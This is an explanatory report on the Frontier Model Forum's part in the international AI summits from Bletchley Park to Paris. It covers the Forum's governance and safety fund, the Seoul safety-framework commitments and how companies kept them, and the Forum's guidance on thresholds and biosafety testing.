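# The Frontier Model Forum at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

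## The Forum's founding and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit body through which large AI developers work on shared safety and security practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. It deals mainly with the danger that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. The Forum and its executive director, Chris Meserole, have taken part in the international AI summits that began a few months after its founding.

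The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, with the UK as co-host, then France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Governments negotiate the declarations at these meetings and decide whether to sign them. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Computer Weekly also reported that the UK and the US refused to sign the Paris declaration. Companies attend by invitation and make their commitments in separate voluntary documents, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024.

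### What the four companies set up

In its first announcement, on 26 July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum offered to "feed into" work that governments already had under way, including the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the OECD's work on risk. *Our mission*, a statement on the Forum's website, lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information.

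The Forum's launch objectives included support for models that would help with problems in health, the environment and cybersecurity, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum's mandates have since dropped that aim and now mostly concern severe risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a safety record, which includes publicly acknowledging that these models pose risks and having review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also commit to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years. A model counts as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed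 for at least twelve months, so a company can trail the leader by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it chose this threshold to include more of the firms that could contribute.

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit. They are probably still members, although the Frontier Model Forum's home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, listed only the four founders in August 2026. The page was probably outdated, since it was still promoting a technical report from April 2025. On 4 June 2026 Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the Forum had six member firms, including Amazon and Meta (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), and the list of announcements in the Forum's *Publications* contained no departure as of September 2026. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a separate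 standards body for frontier AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Forum is small, with revenue from members' fees of about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Each of the six companies has one seat on the board. The board members are Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, a director of AI policy and governance at Meta, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and a director from Amazon's cloud business. Most of them deal with governments and rules in their jobs, and none has a title that suggests running a research laboratory.

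### A director, a fund and a definition

The Forum had no executive director for its first three months. On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the four companies appointed Meserole, who had directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum's notice, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, stressed his experience in the governance and safety of new technologies and introduced the Forum's first two products.

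One was the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The four companies funded it with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum did not publish how much each gave. Grantees were to develop tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. The Forum counted this work towards a promise its members had made at the White House earlier that year to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

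The fund did pay out, though slowly. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second round of more than $5.2 million, to 11 recipients, came only in November 2025. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with original laboratory images, that measure how well a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. This is useful work, and a single company would probably not pay for a test that all its rivals could use. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum reports that it has managed the fund itself since then, which puts the developers' own association in charge of grants for testing their models.

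The other product was a short paper on red teaming. The term comes from military and security exercises in which one side plays the attacker, and AI companies had been using it for various practices. The Forum defined it as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure, and added case studies from its members. It also promised a process for laboratories to tell each other about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities they had found, but the member firms did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025.

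### What the Forum did at Bletchley

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed participants published on the eve of the summit, includes the Forum among companies and trade bodies, between the British firm Faculty AI and Google DeepMind. It also lists all four of the Forum's founders separately, along with Amazon Web Services and Meta, which had not yet joined the Forum. The list names only organisations, so it does not establish that Meserole attended, although as the new director he would have been the obvious person to fill the Forum's single seat.

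On the first day the participants split into eight roundtables, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the chair and main conclusions of each. The chairs included ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK, a scholar from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together and is probably the organisation most like the Forum. Nobody from the Forum chaired a roundtable. The summaries do not attribute remarks to participants, so someone from the Forum may well have spoken, but there is no record of it.

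One of the eight discussions concerned "responsible capability scaling", the idea that a developer should decide in advance what level of risk would require action, and commit to specific safeguards for when a model reaches it. The participants concluded that company policies on this had to improve within months, and that they "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published its own safety policy on 27 October. The Forum had no guidance on the topic in November 2023, though its later guidance on safety frameworks addresses the same problem.

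On the second day, government leaders met company leaders and agreed on a plan under which states would develop their own testing of frontier models and companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies in the room, including all four of the Forum's founders, but does not list the Forum itself. The agreement was non-binding, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that nobody had made clear which models would be tested or when.

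The Forum appears to have attended Bletchley but done little there that it thought worth reporting. The strongest evidence is Meserole's own account of the year in the Frontier Model Forum's *Year in Review* (2023), written seven weeks after the summit. It covers the fund, the first working groups and meetings with industry, academic and civil society leaders, but does not mention Bletchley. Modesty is an unlikely reason, because the Forum's *Progress Update* (August 2024) gives its participation in the Seoul summit as the first example of its early progress. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Meserole had been in the post for a week and was still assembling a team.

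### Who got into the room

Critics of the summit focused on broader issues than the Forum. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign group, had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes the signatories' objections to a "closed door event" that focused on speculative risks from frontier systems, built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. A week earlier Byline Times (2023) had complained that the public could not find out what role the technology industry was playing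 in the summit.

The organisers had given their reasons before the letter came out. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that the government wanted a focused meeting of about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government said it would invite a small number of participants who had already done some thinking on the subject and offer other chances to contribute beforehand. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK hosted some of the earlier discussions. Sunak addressed the choice of topic in a speech on 26 October, arguing that catastrophic risks were nothing to lose sleep over yet but would be extremely serious if they occurred, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government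 AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

These answers explain why the meeting was small but not who got the places, and the guest list partly supports each side on that question. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society and 40 under industry and related organisations, so companies were not the larger group. Several of the industry's sharper critics had places, including the Algorithmic Justice League and two signatories of the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Civil society participants used the summit to issue a statement calling for regulation, which the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* reproduces. But the list includes no trade unions, although the letter's signatories included federations representing tens of millions of workers. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counts half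 of the 40 industry organisations as headquartered in the US.

The Forum's presence is slightly relevant to the complaint. No union had an entry, while the Forum's four founders had five of the 40 industry entries, because Google and Google DeepMind were listed separately. The Forum, which the founders jointly fund, had a sixth.

As the summit closed, Prime Minister Sunak conceded part of the critics' case. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said of the companies, and he proposed government testing as the remedy.

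### Informing and lobbying

The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying", although an association of these companies might seem to be exactly what Sunak and the letter's signatories were worried about. In June 2026, Meserole told the House subcommittee that the testimony was meant to inform public debate and would not argue for specific policy measures.

The Forum's ban on lobbying is its own policy. The law does not require it, since the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, which are free to lobby. There is no public evidence that the Forum has broken the ban in the narrow sense, at Bletchley or since. Its published dealings with the US government up to September 2026 consist of five written comments to federal agencies and one appearance before Congress. US lobbying law exempts both committee testimony and replies to an agency's published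 request for comment.

The claim is weaker if the word is used in its ordinary sense. In the same testimony, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and the existing channels include the Forum's. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government could become public. All of this may be sensible, but it is also what a trade association would ask for, because the member firms carry the legal risk.

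The Forum's structure gives little reassurance here. The companies fund it through fees, and their policy staff make up most of its board. As a counterweight, the founders promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives, first in July 2023 and again in October. In December, Meserole wrote that the Forum would announce it in the new year. The December 2025 annual report lists only the six company representatives, and the Forum's September 2026 description of its governance still includes no advisory board.

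## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and whether companies kept them

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a plan that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what results would require action, and what the company will then do.

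### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments.

Most of the substance comes under the first outcome. A company must assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers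 that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It must also say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The other two outcomes are vaguer. Companies commit to assigning staff and resources to the work and reporting publicly on its progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They also commit to explaining "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing risks.

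The promise to halt is the boldest part, but each company defines "intolerable" for itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It also judges whether a model has reached the threshold and whether its own safeguards are good enough. The signatories accepted a real constraint by agreeing that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but they appointed nobody to make that assessment and agreed on no penalty. They also reserved the right to change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the promise to halt, provided that they announced the change and gave reasons.

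Governments had a plan that might have reduced this freedom. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to discuss proposals before the Paris summit, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe.

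### The Forum's part

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments individually, without the Frontier Model Forum as a signatory. The Forum reported in August 2024 that all six of its members had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta had joined the Forum the day before the commitments were announced. The other ten signatories were Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

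The Forum attended the summit and is on the participants list in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In one of the 25 statements in the UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Meserole called the commitments "a significant step forward" and offered to help "turn the commitments into practice". It is unclear whether Meserole spoke at the summit, because the UK Government programme names only the co-chairs of the sessions.

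There appears to be no public evidence that the Forum helped write the commitments. Their text does not mention it, and in the announcement the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, credited the companies, working with the two governments. Staff of the member firms may well have compared drafts through the Forum, which exists to share practices, but that is a guess, and most of the signatories were not members.

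The commitments' central idea, the safety framework, also predated the Forum's work on it. METR, a research non-profit that studies frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the first company policy followed that September. The Forum wrote in August 2024 that it had "begun work" on the subject, so its contribution seems to have come mostly after Seoul, in guidance on what a framework should contain. In November 2024 Meserole also spoke at a round table billed as a "first assessment" of voluntary corporate commitments, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Chris Meserole*.

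### Who published a framework

The list of signatories grew to 20. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that organisations were added on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR's lists imply that the four later signatories were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

It is hard to establish exactly how many companies had published a framework by the day of the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracked the promises, announced on 19 February that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met all the components of the commitments. A company could have published a framework and still failed this stricter test.

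By April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 developers with published frameworks and saw "a growing industry consensus". The count is correct, but it overstates how many of the original signatories had delivered because it includes Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. About two months after the deadline, ten of the first 16 had published.

Progress then stopped. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published safety frameworks. METR's count in December was still 12, and its list had the same companies as the Forum's.

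| Signatories | Had published by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Others that signed in May 2024 | Cohere, G42, Naver, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Two of the eight had published something related. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a plan for severe risks. The other six, including Inflection, had published nothing related. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul announcement that "we look forward to discussing our safety framework" in Paris.

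The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. Using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, it found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent Chinese developers in the index, never signed the commitments.

All of the Forum's members that signed have published their frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. Membership may have helped, but selection probably explains much of the difference. The Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, and some members had frameworks before they signed.

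### Whether the frameworks match the promise

Soon after the announcement, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people paid almost no attention to what was in the existing frameworks or whether companies followed them. Several groups have since read the frameworks closely.

In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments call for all three. Amazon, a Forum member, had a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development. Cohere's framework had none of the three. It covered malware, child sexual exploitation material, illegal discrimination and similar harms, which are serious but are not the class of risk the commitments were meant to address.

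The companies that set thresholds defined them differently. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is met if a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is met if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. Meta's depends on what its model would "uniquely" enable. A model that only matched what a rival already offered might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Shared government thresholds could have resolved these differences, but in December 2025 the companies were still using their own.

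*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young field. The scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did.

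Every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The signatories had agreed in Seoul that outsiders should be able to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold, but outsiders cannot do this if they cannot work out where the threshold is. This seems a more serious failing than the missing documents, because it affects the companies with the most capable models.

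### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise is against Google, a founding member of the Forum. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model, without a model card, which reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

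On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. According to TIME, the letter said the release "sets a dangerous precedent". The signatories asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to give a timeline for publishing safety evaluations (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025).

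Before the letter came out, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of reneging on commitments was "inaccurate", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. By then Google had published a six-page model card, three weeks after making the model available as a "preview". One governance expert called the card "meager".

Google has a defence in the wording of the Seoul commitments. It had published a safety framework. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline and did not mention model cards. A late report also does not show that Google skipped the tests. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about outside involvement, because the commitments require companies to explain it and Google had not confirmed whether bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute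 had tested the model.

Google's conduct is harder to defend under the White House promise to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Even if it didn't, the public used the model for three weeks without any published account of its safety testing, and a transparency promise that allows this is not worth much.

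A second dispute involved Google's framework, which commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that uses visual puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The score more than doubled, which is hard to see as anything but a material increase, though the update may have been harmless, since a score on visual puzzles is weak evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. As Model Republic pointed out, no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model's release.

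### Rewriting the frameworks

A company can also change its framework before the framework constrains it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, reached version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4. Most frameworks will need frequent revision while the science is this immature, and the Seoul text allows for it.

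The Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's February revision of its framework a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urged the company to reverse it. It said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all members of the Forum, had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is a campaigning organisation, but a panel of seven outside experts graded the nine companies' frameworks, and they still gave Anthropic's the highest mark, a B-minus. The institute also credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

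Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they would support an option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. There is a reasonable case for this condition. If a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer.

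In Seoul, the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The pledge did not mention rivals, although competition was the foreseeable reason a company might want to abandon it. Stelling and colleagues warned that when companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards across the industry can fall together.

The four companies kept the right to change course if they explained themselves publicly, so whether they are in breach depends on whether they did. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Their study predates Anthropic's version 3.0, so it does not cover that revision.

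### From promise to law

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the lead author of the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the official announcement and praised the promise to halt dangerous models, but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the signatory xAI, said the pledges would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. There was already reason to doubt that promises alone would be enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK's safety institute the early access to models agreed at Bletchley.

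California went furthest in turning the Seoul promise into a legal requirement. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and must cover models that it uses only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

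The duty to comply is an important addition because a state can now punish a company for ignoring its own framework. But the company still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds. A $1 million fine is small for firms of this size, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, so the law could encourage companies to promise less. The evidence from 2026 does not show whether companies have done so.

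Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code and that Meta refused. Mistral also signed, so regulators may eventually see a framework from the company that the public has not seen.

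The US federal government still relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It centres on internal controls and independent audits. The Seoul signatories had not promised to accept such audits. Four of the six companies belong to the Forum, and they again signed in their own names.

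## The Forum's guidance on safety frameworks and the Paris summit, 2025

Six months after 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, only a handful of developers had done so. The Forum set out to explain what these frameworks should contain. It published a brief on their components in November 2024 and another on thresholds three days before the Paris summit, then four longer technical reports between April and August 2025. The work relies heavily on member firms' staff, along with outside experts, according to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*. Much of the guidance therefore describes what the members were already doing.

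### Five components

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 8 November 2024, divides a framework into five parts and matches each to paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

1. Risk identification. The company works out which severe risks its models could create, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. It also explains how it will keep this picture accurate, for example by tracing the steps through which someone could use a model to cause harm.
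2. Thresholds. The company sets the level of capability or risk at which it will add safeguards, and the level it would consider unacceptable without them. It gives its reasons and, "as appropriate", discloses what outside experts or its home government contributed.
3. Assessment. The company describes how and when it will test whether a model has reached a threshold.
4. Mitigation. The company describes the safeguards for each threshold, such as security against theft of the model and measures against misuse after release. It commits to act, for instance by restricting development and public release, if those safeguards are inadequate.
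5. Governance. The company explains who oversees the framework, how it can be changed and how outsiders took part in developing it.

Most of this reorganizes the Seoul text to make it easier to use. The new detail is mainly about testing, where the Forum suggested that a company might reassess risks with every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in a model's relevant capabilities. Over a 64-fold increase, the twofold interval would trigger six rounds of testing and the sixfold interval only two. The Forum did not explain what it would mean for a capability to double.

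The Forum's wording on halting is weaker than the Seoul pledge, which covered both development and deployment. In its summary table, the Forum asks for "a commitment to pause development or deployment to the public". A company could satisfy that by holding back a release while it continued to train the model or use it internally. Amazon's framework has no condition for halting development, so it fits the Forum's wording better than the Seoul pledge's.

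### Capability and risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025, explains why companies find it hard to set the thresholds their frameworks depend on.

A risk threshold limits the harm that a company will accept, usually expressed as a probability combined with a severity. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A model that only vetted hospital researchers can use poses much less risk than a model with the same capabilities that anyone can download.

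Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but the Forum considered them very difficult to apply to AI. Aviation has long accident records and aircraft fail in well-understood ways, while frontier AI has little history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, which the Forum said should follow a "multilateral discussion" with everyone involved in developing and using AI.

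Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they can miss how people will use a model after its release. The Forum still called them "an effective compromise", and they are the most common type in published frameworks. It had less confidence in thresholds based on computing power, because a small, efficient model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The Forum saw promise in a fourth approach, in which developers start from a catastrophic outcome and assess whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause it. Meta, a member firm, had published that approach four days earlier.

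The Forum's preference for capability thresholds is reasonable while nobody can estimate the risks reliably. But it postpones the question of how much risk the public should bear, which governments had agreed in Seoul to work on together. The think tank CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to take the first steps in Paris. On the day the Forum published its brief, Meserole joined a panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?" with a nuclear safety official and an aerospace engineer, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The UK's AI Safety Institute co-organised the session. The summit declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does not mention thresholds.

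### The biosafety threshold, step by step

The clearest example of the Forum's method is its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published on 12 May 2025, after the summit. The paper addresses the risk that a model could give someone with little scientific training enough help to make a biological weapon. Such a person would normally lack the knowledge to carry out the work or fix an experiment that had gone wrong.

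The Forum found that all six members had adopted versions of one threshold, which it called "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited expertise obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. The members' wording in May 2025 differed in three respects.

| Member firm | Who receives the help | Compared with | How much help |
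|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other public research or tools | "Material uplift" |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly assist" |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated | "Significantly assist" |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Other public research or tools | "Sufficient" capabilities to succeed |
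| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people, with a higher tier for the low-skilled | Not stated | "Meaningful uplift" |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |

The next step is testing, for which the Frontier Model Forum had described three main methods in December 2024. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test that the Forum's fund supported. Red teaming also looks for ways around the model's safeguards. Controlled studies measure how well people do a task, comparing a group that has the model's help with a group that uses something else, such as an internet search. Developers run many of these tests before adding safeguards, to see what the model can do without them.

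The Forum advised developers to focus on the steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck, including acquiring materials and troubleshooting laboratory work. It did not think a single test would be enough, and said it was still unclear what combination of evidence would be.

If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting it from theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that the company then tests whether the safeguards work and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This testing is essential because, as the Forum reported, safety training often changes a model only superficially, so a safeguard that blocks a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

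The guidance leaves the hardest decisions to each company. Suppose novices with a new model complete a laboratory task in 40% of attempts, against 25% for novices with a search engine. None of the six thresholds gives a number for deciding whether that difference is "significant" or "meaningful". If the comparison group can also use last year's models and succeeds in 38% of attempts, the new model adds only two percentage points, although novices have become much more capable of doing harm. A fixed baseline year avoids this problem, but the Forum worried that it would become outdated as other tools improved.

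The Forum acknowledged that "significant" was subjective and that this could make companies' results hard to compare. It also warned that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. For that reason, it treated the threshold mainly as a trigger for more assessment or safeguards, and a company can cross it without having to stop.

Outsiders trying to check these judgements get different information from each company. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed available, but each included useful details that the other two left out. A full account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, so companies have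 a reason to withhold some results. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed dividing information into three tiers: public, shared with trusted experts, and kept within the company.

### The Forum's event in Paris

The Forum held one of the summit's roughly 100 side events, "Securing the Future of AI: Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches", at the École normale supérieure on 11 February 2025, the summit's second day. According to the programme entry, ENS-PSL's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), the Forum wanted to help align the various approaches to AI safety and security. One panel was to cover the science and best practice of frameworks, and the other how to begin agreeing on their main elements within international technical standards bodies.

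The Forum later thanked ten panellists by name without giving their employers. At least five worked for member firms: Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft, Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic, Christian Troncoso of Amazon, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI. Chris Painter of METR and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, came from outside the member firms. It is less clear where the other three, Jonas Kgomo, Shane Witnov and Yonadav Shavit, worked at the time.

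The programme had described an "inclusive set of global experts". Painter and Touzet were serious choices, because both worked for organisations that scrutinise companies' frameworks. But none of the seven panellists with known employers worked for a government or a standards body, which is odd for an event about agreeing on international standards.

Meserole's part in the event is uncertain. Someone from the Forum was to moderate each panel, and Meserole, as executive director, would have been a natural choice, but neither the programme nor the Forum's annual report names the moderators. Meserole's speaker page lists only a session in the same room that afternoon, on safety and security in the life sciences. ENS-PSL's *Realizing the Transformative Power of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center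 for Health Security among the other speakers.

### A summit about investment

The main summit had other priorities. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, roughly ten times Bletchley's number, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists the five themes as public interest in AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron spoke of AI as a force for progress, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that hasty legislation could kill it.

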